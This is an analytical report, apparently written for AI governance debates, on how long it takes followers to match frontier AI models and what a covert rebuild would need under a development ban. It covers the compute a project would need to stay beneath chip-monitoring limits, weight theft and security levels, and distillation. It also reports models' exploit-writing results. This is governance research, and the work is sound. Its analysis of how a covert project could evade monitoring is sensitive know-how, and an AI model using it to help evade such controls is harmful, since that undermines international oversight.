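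Open-weight developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as the model that caught up, after 14 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, names Meta's Llama-3-405B instead, also after more than a year. The two analyses used different tests, so their agreement on the rough length of the lag makes it slightly more credible.

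The GPT-4 period is also the closest example of rivals catching a leader that has stopped, because the frontier barely moved. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the first rival in Epoch AI's table to score above GPT-4, after eleven and a half months. That is close to the year that the AI Futures Project allows for China to catch a halted United States. It doesn't confirm the estimate, because it is a single case, OpenAI hadn't actually halted, rivals could use GPT-4 the whole time, and both models' scores are uncertain by several points.

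OpenAI released o1-preview, its first large reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later. R1 is the usual example of how fast a new method spreads, and results on Epoch AI's index support that view. Catching up took longer on WeirdML, where R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model, but neither it nor its successors had matched the o1 models eleven months after o1-preview's release.

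SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle that fits these cases. A leading lab finds a new method, trains a model with it and jumps ahead. Other labs then work out what it did and close the gap. If that is right, an average over several years mixes the large gaps at the start of a cycle with the small ones at the end. Epoch AI found that the gap has sometimes disappeared. In the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). Then o1-mini came out and the gap opened again. If a ban began just after a jump, followers would have much more to rebuild than if it began just before.

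### Why current estimates run from three months to ten

Epoch AI reported in October 2025 that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by three months on average since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months. These figures don't show a trend, because they are close and Epoch AI calculated them differently. The earlier figure was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. In 2025 Epoch AI measured the distance between the open and closed records at each score, and in 2026 it calculated the lag for each day and took the average.

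Both averages make the lag look shorter, because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as a match. Its 2026 method recalculates the scores many times from resampled test results and counts an open model as caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model had to score higher outright, the 2026 average would be six months. The gap in scores also suggests a longer lag, since open models were 8 points behind on average and the frontier takes nearly seven months to gain that much.

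Estimates of the lag vary most with the choice of test. Across 17 benchmarks, open models in 2026 were about 4 to 6 months behind frontier models on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions. On both kinds, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more heavily to tests they can see. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, also thinks public benchmarks are easier to overfit. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), he put the gap at a steady six months and expected it to stay between six and nine months. He warned that an average across tests can hide a much worse result on one of them.

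The Chinese company Z.ai placed the coding ability of its model GLM-5.2 between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models that were weeks old. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran its own tests, reported in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public set of real software bugs, compared with 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On programming tasks that CAISI had written and never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on these private tasks than Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

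Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to protect their questions often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some closed developers have also had access to part of a supposedly private test. The private figures are still probably the better guide for a ban, because a ban is meant to stop covert projects from regaining real abilities rather than high scores on familiar tests.

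*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The low end of the newer range comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular skill, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The high end comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has few simulations of that kind, but the attack is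 closer to the sustained independent work that bans are mostly concerned with.

In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model in this field and scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. This doesn't show that the lag grew after July, because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag of about seven months, found in September, on following the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. It also lists an estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the frontier within a year or less. That estimate matters for small groups, although the companies that trained those models had far more than consumer hardware.

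### The lag between the United States and China

*Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*, an Epoch AI study from around January 2026, gives seven months as the average lag since 2023. That is longer than the lag between open and closed models, even though most of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese. The two figures differ partly because the seven-month average includes the period before about the middle of 2024, when Meta, an American company, made the best open models and Chinese developers were further behind.

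Newer measurements mostly show shorter lags. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Kimi K3 reduced the overall lag on Epoch AI's index to a little over four months in July. By 13 August, no Chinese model in the index had beaten Kimi K3, and the lag had grown back to more than five months.

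Those figures fit the AI Futures Project's estimate of the American lead, but they can't be used to test its estimate of how long China would need to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

### How quickly others matched Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. It gave access to organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software before attackers had similar tools. This is the best recent case of a developer trying to limit access to a capability, although Anthropic never hid its existence.

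OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and some people argued that it was just as good. CAISI's results, in percent, show where they were right:

| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing exploits (ExploitBench) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 21.4 |
| Security puzzles (CTF Archive) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 39.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 80.1 | 78.0 | 41.7 |
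| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 89.6 | 81.0 | 75.3 |
| Olympiad-level science (FrontierScience) | 83.0 | 79.0 | 74.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 91.4 |

On four of the six tests, the difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The large exception is exploit development (turning a known weakness into a working attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains why people missed this gap. Some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. Others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so a large gap could not show up.

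Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The estimate uses an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them about exploits. On the same index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend. If other developers had kept to that trend, they would have reached the level of Mythos Preview around November.

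Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding weaknesses, but that advance may have been small, leaving rivals little to match. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations jumped after April, but so did spending on finding them, since Project Glasswing offered up to $100 million of model use. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, had already run other AI tools over their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

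OpenAI had probably passed Mythos Preview in attacks on whole networks by December. In April, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that, in every run they completed, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI has not published results for other companies' models on the harder simulation, so they can't be compared directly. The lag was eight months at most and could have been much shorter.

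It is harder to say whether a Chinese or open-weight developer has matched Mythos Preview. In May, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the model's scores on key benchmarks as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) had argued before Kimi K3's release that open models had closed the gap.

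Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at producing exploits in government tests that CAISI (2026) ran with AISI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. But AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given initial access. Mythos Preview had stood out for roughly the same ability in AISI's own test a little over three months earlier.

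By October, GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Counting back six to seven months from October, using Barry's figure for that month, gives a range of mid-March to mid-April, which includes the date Mythos Preview was announced. So GLM-5.3 may have matched Mythos Preview or may still be just short of it. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two on the same exploit tests.

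So Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public did little to delay other American developers, who were already close to matching it. It may have slowed everyone else more, since they couldn't learn from the model. But with only one case and nothing to compare it to, we can't separate that effect from the ordinary difficulty of the work.

### Why a secret rebuild could take longer than these lags

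The followers in these cases had investors, customers and legal access to chips, and they could recruit staff openly. They could also use the leader's latest model, and many trained their own models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. A covert project would lose some, and possibly all, of these advantages.

The leader's help seems to have mattered a lot. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By Gan's square-root rule, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power does research at about a third of its pace, so working alone it would fall about eight months further behind each year. But the gap has stayed at around six months, so the followers must have got most of their progress from the leaders, from each other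 or from using their chips unusually well.

A lag can also be much shorter than the project behind it. OpenAI can't have developed GPT-5.5 in the sixteen days after the Mythos Preview announcement. It had already been working towards the same abilities, as the inventors in Merton's lists often were. Suppose a follower starts work eight months before the leader's release and finishes four months after it. The lag is four months, but the project took twelve, and someone starting from nothing during a ban would have to do all of that work. Followers that train legally until the day a halt begins are in a much better position, because they can build on their half-finished work.

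### Why it could take less time

However, a state might catch up faster than MiniMax and Z.ai did. They had little computing power, whereas a government could combine the chips of all its companies. Large developers with comparable resources have matched each other faster than open-weight developers have matched them on average. On Epoch AI's index, Google passed OpenAI's o1 after three and a half months and GPT-5 after about the same time. Anthropic passed GPT-5.5 Pro in under seven weeks.

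Companies also aim for a level of capability that keeps rising. Customers have little reason to pay for a model that matches last year's best, so a follower may skip that level and use its chips to train a more ambitious model that takes longer to finish. A covert project could aim for a fixed level and stop when it got there. It could also settle for a model that no company would want to sell because it was slow, expensive to run or poor at everything except the forbidden task.

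Followers sometimes release their models late, too. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, so publication dates made it look much further behind GPT-3 than it was. A state project would have no reason to publish. Inspectors who judged rivals by their public models could therefore underestimate them, especially the rivals they were most worried about.

### Models that nobody has released

Leading companies also hold models back, which makes the measured lag too short. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023, so DeepSeek's 14-month lag should be more than 16 months when counted from the end of training. Epoch AI warns that closed developers sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, and Mythos Preview is missing from the scores used in the first table above. If a leader releases a model three months after finishing it, and a follower releases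 a matching model four months later, as soon as it is finished, the true lag is seven months.

The errors cancel out when both sides delay release by the same amount, but not when a frontier company keeps its best model for internal use while its open-weight rivals publish theirs as soon as they can, which is roughly the present situation. A halt would freeze those internal models too. If the ban based its limit on publicly available models, a covert project might pass the limit while still well short of the best internal models. If governments measured the frontier by the internal models, the project would have further to go than any published lag implies, and it would be trying to match models that few people outside the company had seen working.

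## How methods and models spread, and what a ban would stop

Followers keep up with the frontier partly because so much of the leaders' work reaches them. In Gan's model, this diffusion supplies about four-fifths of a follower's progress at the moment the leader halts. The model treats every kind of help as one flow, but real followers read papers, hire people, train on the outputs of stronger models, download weights and sometimes steal. A ban could stop most of these routes from bringing in anything new, but a covert project would still have what it had already collected, and that material would stay useful for longer than it does now because the frontier would have stopped moving.

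### Published papers

Chinese developers often release a model's weights together with a detailed technical report, as Chan told Congress, and competitors pick up the methods. Z.ai, for example, adopted a design from DeepSeek that reduces the computing power and memory a transformer needs. The leading American companies reveal less, but others can sometimes work out a method from very little information. Epoch AI gives the example of a small team of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.

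A developer that knows a method still has to test it. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not removed their need for research. Epoch AI says that even a developer who understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

A ban on research, like the one in MIRI's draft, would stop new papers but leave the old ones in circulation. Plan A would do nearly the opposite by making new research public. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the plan's "total research transparency". Everyone could see roughly anything that an AI researcher could see, including training code and network designs. The weights would be kept secret, even from the researchers. A covert project would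 then get the methods that companies now keep secret, and its rebuild would depend almost entirely on chips and engineering.

### People who change jobs

When researchers change jobs, they take tacit knowledge with them, along with secrets they may have promised to keep. They move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral AI, and from universities to the big laboratories. The flow between China and the United States seems to favour the Americans. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), and Epoch AI notes that the vast majority of Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay. Pay is probably one reason, since early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

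A secret can also spread without anyone changing jobs. Lambert writes that people in Silicon Valley accept that engineers tell friends the latest technical secrets of their models. Some leaks lead to criminal charges. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Nobody seems to have measured how much time a follower saves by hiring someone from a leader, so any estimate is mostly guesswork.

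A ban could make experienced people easier to recruit because it would put thousands of frontier engineers out of their usual work. Their knowledge would also stay current, since the best methods a year into a halt would still be the ones they knew when it began, whereas someone who left a leading laboratory a year ago is now a year behind. Governments could slow recruitment by keeping former staff in permitted jobs and interviewing them, but this would do little against a state that recruited from its own companies.

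### Distillation and the dispute over Chinese models

To distil a model (the teacher), a developer sends it many tasks, saves the answers and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. In the original, stricter method, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next word. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for that, so outsiders have to train the student on the text of the answers. The most useful text includes the teacher's step-by-step reasoning, which OpenAI and Google hide from users.

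Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model is contentious. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to a House committee that month, according to testimony by Yusuf Mahmood.

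The accusations grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July. The White House claimed that Moonshot had used one of Anthropic's best models, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says* (2026). OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on OpenAI's, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

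In September America's NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since late 2024. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), calls distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and says it makes development significantly faster. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also say that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training costs leaves out distilled data. They think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but they don't accuse it of directing them.

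None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the September allegations. Egypt Independent reports that Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, denied distillation in a July interview with Chinese state media. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce dismissed the July accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) reports that, after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world.

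The ministry's general denial is hard to accept, because Chinese researchers have written about the practice. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs* (2026) and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. It is still unclear how much the outputs helped.

### How much of the small lag distillation explains

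Lambert, who has distilled models himself, thinks distillation has a real but limited effect. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, while Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens of this kind. He thought the MiniMax and Moonshot data could noticeably improve a model, but he didn't consider it a crucial factor in what the Chinese companies had achieved.

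Distilled text mainly helps at the start of a model's later training. Most of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. The model has to make those attempts itself, which uses most of the computing power. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) gives the same account from Zyphra, an AI company that also distils other developers' models. On the White House's charge, Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on Kimi K3. If he's right, Moonshot would have had nearly the same model without Fable 5.

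Epoch AI thinks distillation helps somewhat more. It guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. As a rough estimate, Gan's square-root rule implies that a developer working alone with a tenth of the leader's computing power would fall about eight months further behind the leader each year. If distillation made its chips four times as productive, it would fall a little over four months further behind. On these numbers, distillation provides nearly half of the help the developer needs to keep the gap from growing. The true share is probably smaller, because the calculation applies the saving to all of the developer's research, while distillation mostly saves on training.

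Followers could also partly replace the training data they get from American models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access to those models would be a temporary setback, felt most by independent companies and least by large ones with plenty of their own data. Beren thinks Chinese experts could write training examples of similar quality, but that hiring them would be slower and much more expensive than distilling.

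A halt would end the distillation of a closed model only if its developer also switched the model off. Both MIRI's draft and Plan A would leave existing models running, so customers could keep collecting outputs unless the companies found a way to stop them. Lambert thinks stopping them completely is almost impossible while the models are on sale.

Even if every closed model went offline, the outputs already collected would remain. Lambert's upper estimate of 400 billion tokens comes to less than two terabytes of text, which fits on a portable drive. A covert project could train on these outputs, but it couldn't get new ones from the closed models for tasks the original collectors had overlooked. An open-weight model might serve as the teacher for those tasks. Lambert notes that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that researchers have sometimes got better results from a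 smaller one.

### Open-weight models as a floor

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can cut off their access to it. They can run the model, train it further or distil it. A ban could forbid new releases and make websites take down old ones, but downloaded copies would remain on computers around the world. Anyone with enough chips and a copy of the best open-weight model available when a ban begins would therefore keep that level of capability, whatever rules came later.

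Open-weight models are already highly capable. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but not Claude Fable 5, in Moonshot's own tests. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* quotes Moonshot as conceding "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models. If open models trail the frontier by about six months when a ban begins, everyone will still have roughly the capabilities that were at the frontier six months earlier. A ban with a limit below that level would have to remove capabilities people already have.

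How much of this a small group could use depends on its hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. At four bits each, the precision Moonshot used for an earlier Kimi model, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a group would need 18 of them just to hold the model. MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would be slightly too low for K3 but high enough for many smaller models.

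Smaller models can do less, even after distillation. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion weights scored 62 percent on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 71.5 percent for R1. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 34 percent. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A small group limited to small models could therefore keep less capability under a ban than a state with a data centre, at least until someone trains better small models.

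Governments can influence the floor only before the ban. Every stronger open-weight release raises it permanently, so it would keep rising during a year of negotiations if companies kept publishing such models.

### Stolen and kept weights

A covert project with a copy of a closed frontier model would start at the old frontier and need only enough chips to run the model. If the model was good enough to do AI research, it could also help the project go further. No other route would give the project nearly as much, so securing the weights before a halt matters more than almost anything inspectors could do about papers or staff.

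The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined five levels of protection against theft. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops criminal gangs and many disloyal employees, and level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states.

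The Financial Times reported in December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below it (summarised in Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at about level 3. Lisa Thiergart, who works on standards for level 5, estimated in a talk called *Security* that most were between finishing level 2 and properly reaching level 3. AI Lab Watch points out that Anthropic doesn't claim its current security standard would stop a state programme that specifically targeted the company. Outsiders can't check these ratings, but all of them are well below the level needed to keep out a determined major power.

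Level 5 is a long way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is only a first version of its requirements. Sella Nevo told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would need to cover only the small groups who work directly with the weights. But he said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. A ban that took frontier models offline would therefore make the remaining copies easier to guard, but this weakness would remain if customers could still use the models online.

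Secret methods are harder to guard than model weights in one respect, because an engineer can memorise an idea. A company can make it difficult to send out several terabytes of weights by limiting how much data leaves its network. RAND has since extended its framework to these "algorithmic insights" and lists 44 ways an attacker might get them. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, where staff might well discuss such methods. A stolen method is still worth much less than stolen weights, because the thief has to train the model.

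Some violators wouldn't need to steal a model, because a company or its government could keep a copy of the company's own model when a halt began. Inspectors who watched the company delete its weights couldn't tell from that whether someone had copied them earlier. Given the security ratings above, governments planning a ban should probably assume that any major power that badly wanted the frontier weights either had them already or could get them before the halt took effect.

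### Spread within a country and between countries

Engineers in the same country can talk to each other, change employers easily and share suppliers. Lambert thinks Chinese companies build on each other's published work more deliberately than American ones do, and have closer ties to their country's scientific institutions. He thinks this lets new standards and breakthroughs spread faster than gossip does in Silicon Valley.

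More of the spread between the United States and China happens through things that people can download or query. Researchers in both countries used to do much of their work on Meta's Llama models, and now they use Alibaba's Qwen. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American companies also build products on Chinese open models. Nearly 200 American startups urged their government not to cut off access to these models, according to China's Ministry of Commerce.

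American export controls are the nearest thing to a test of blocking hardware while leaving the other routes open. Since October 2022, they have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Chan says the controls have slowed Chinese developers, who are still only months behind. He attributes the small gap to a likely mix of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation. Nobody has measured the separate effect of each, so the episode can't show how far behind Chinese companies would be if they had also lost access to American models.

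Chinese companies have responded to a shortage of chips by relying heavily on networks that use only some of their weights for each token, and on storing weights as less precise numbers to save memory. American companies use these methods too, but Chan describes efficiency as much more central to the Chinese effort. Much of this work is public, so a covert project with few chips could draw on years of research into its problem, which a ban could not take back.

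Cutting the remaining links between countries would most hurt followers with little computing power and few experienced people. It would hurt a large state less, because the state could pool everything its companies had learned, including whatever they had collected from abroad.

| Route | Before a halt | During a halt | What it gives a covert project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Open | Old papers remain. New ones stop under MIRI's draft and increase under Plan A | Methods that it still has to get working |
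| Staff | Open within a country, narrower between countries | Open unless governments keep track of former staff, and hard to close against a state recruiting at home | Tacit knowledge and some secret methods |
| Distillation of closed models | Open, although companies forbid rivals to do it | Closed if developers switch the models off, but saved outputs remain | A faster start to the later stages of training |
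| Open-weight models | Open | New releases stop, but downloaded copies remain | A working model, often some months behind the old frontier, that can also serve as a teacher |
| Theft of secret methods | Probably open to capable states | Open while files and people who know the methods remain | Fewer experiments before the main training run |
| Stolen or kept weights | Probably open to capable states | Closed only for models that developers have deleted or secured, and earlier copies remain | The old capability itself, given enough chips to run it |

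## How much computing power a rebuild would need

A covert project with 10,000 H100 chips and no copy of the weights would need at most about ten months to do the final training run for most Claude models released in 2026. The experiments before that run could easily use more computing power than the run itself. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for both, so a project that starts late in a halt may need far fewer chips.

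### How long a training run takes

The length of a training run depends on four numbers:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. If a developer gets 40 percent of the top speed, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second, and a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 289 days. With 500,000 chips, it takes about 6 days.

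MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips is based on a faster speed. To perform 10²⁴ operations in two years, 16 H100s would each need to perform about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 2.5 times as many as in the example above. The earlier training times for a project with 500,000 chips are based on the same faster speed. An H100 can come close to it by using less precise numbers, which doubles the chip's top speed but makes a training run harder to keep stable. At the slower speed, the 16 chips would need about five years.

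### What frontier models need now

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that some had taken considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, says the count includes the later stages of training.

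Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from public clues, replied in the thread that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more computing power. He uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5 and expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January.

| Training run | Operations | On 10,000 H100s | On 100,000 H100s | On 500,000 H100s |
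|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 289 days | 29 days | 6 days |
| Fable 5 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 years | 87 days | 17 days |
| Anthropic's next large model (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 11.9 years | 1.2 years | 87 days |

The Fable 5 row is probably the best guide to a frontier model of late 2026. Nesov suspects that the newer Fable 5.2 is the same model with extra training, which would raise the figure. Other companies may use more. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model above 10²⁶ operations, and that the largest runs were growing 4.6-fold each year. At that rate, the largest run at the end of 2026 would be at least 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a project that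 didn't know Anthropic's secret methods would need more operations than Anthropic did.

Estimates from outside can be badly wrong. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, counting only the weights that the model uses for that token. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use 650 billion weights at a time and learned from 120 tokens for each of those weights:

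6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the two guesses to about 450 billion and 60, which gives 7 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. That shortens the run on 10,000 chips from almost two and a half years to seven months.

backslashN called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring chips, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than Plan A's authors had assumed. That is a fair conclusion for a project with around 10,000 chips. It matters less for the 500,000-chip project in Plan A, which could already have finished a final run within weeks and would spend most of its years on research. Nesov's answer was that the damage depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need.

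### What the formula leaves out

If one in three training runs fails halfway through, a project will waste an average of a quarter of a run before it succeeds, which extends 289 days to about 360.

Developers also use existing models to write training data and practice tasks, and an estimate based on the model's weights and the text it learned from leaves out that work. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. A project could therefore match an old model's ability to predict text and still fall well short of what that model could do. McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, but the same number of operations can take longer at this stage because the model has to write long attempts token by token, and chips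 usually achieve a smaller share of their top speed when generating text than when training on it.

Experiments are probably the largest omission. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, according to the filing for its stock market listing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that money went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes 69 million hours of H100 time. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $140 million, or roughly 3 percent of half of Anthropic's bill. Five such runs in those six months would have used less than a sixth of the research budget.

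The rest paid for experiments, but also for safety research, for generating data and perhaps for larger runs that Anthropic hasn't released. Still, the final runs seem to be a small part of what a leading company spends on research, as they are at MiniMax and Z.ai.

A rebuild should need fewer experiments than the original work. If it still used three times as much computing power on experiments as on the final run, developing a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take a little over three years on 10,000 H100s, compared with ten months for the final run alone.

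Anthropic's spending offers a rough check on the total. The company spent $433 million on computing power in 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At $2 an hour for each H100, that would rent about 25,000 of them for a year. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, the first rival to pass GPT-4. The spending covered research, training and serving customers, so it is a generous allowance for one year, but it leaves out what Anthropic had learned in earlier years.

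### What a shortage of research chips costs

Gan's square-root rule assumes that research slows only because chips are scarce. A covert project would probably be short of researchers too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt that includes both:

rate of progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

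Research labour can come from people or AI. A project with a two-hundredth of a competitor's research chips and equally productive researchers would need about 11 years to do one year of the competitor's work, a little less than the square-root rule implies. If it also had only a tenth of the research labour, it would need 38 years. The exponents are assumptions, so the difference between 11 and 38 years is more useful than either number.

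AI systems could supply some of the missing labour, but they need chips to run, and faster engineering helps only until the team runs out of computing power for experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI tools made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up overall progress by only 15 to 20 percent. METR attributed 80 percent of Anthropic's recent acceleration in research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, arguing that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more research chips as its researchers became more productive. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of research chips would slow a covert project more than METR's figure suggests.

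### How better methods reduce the need

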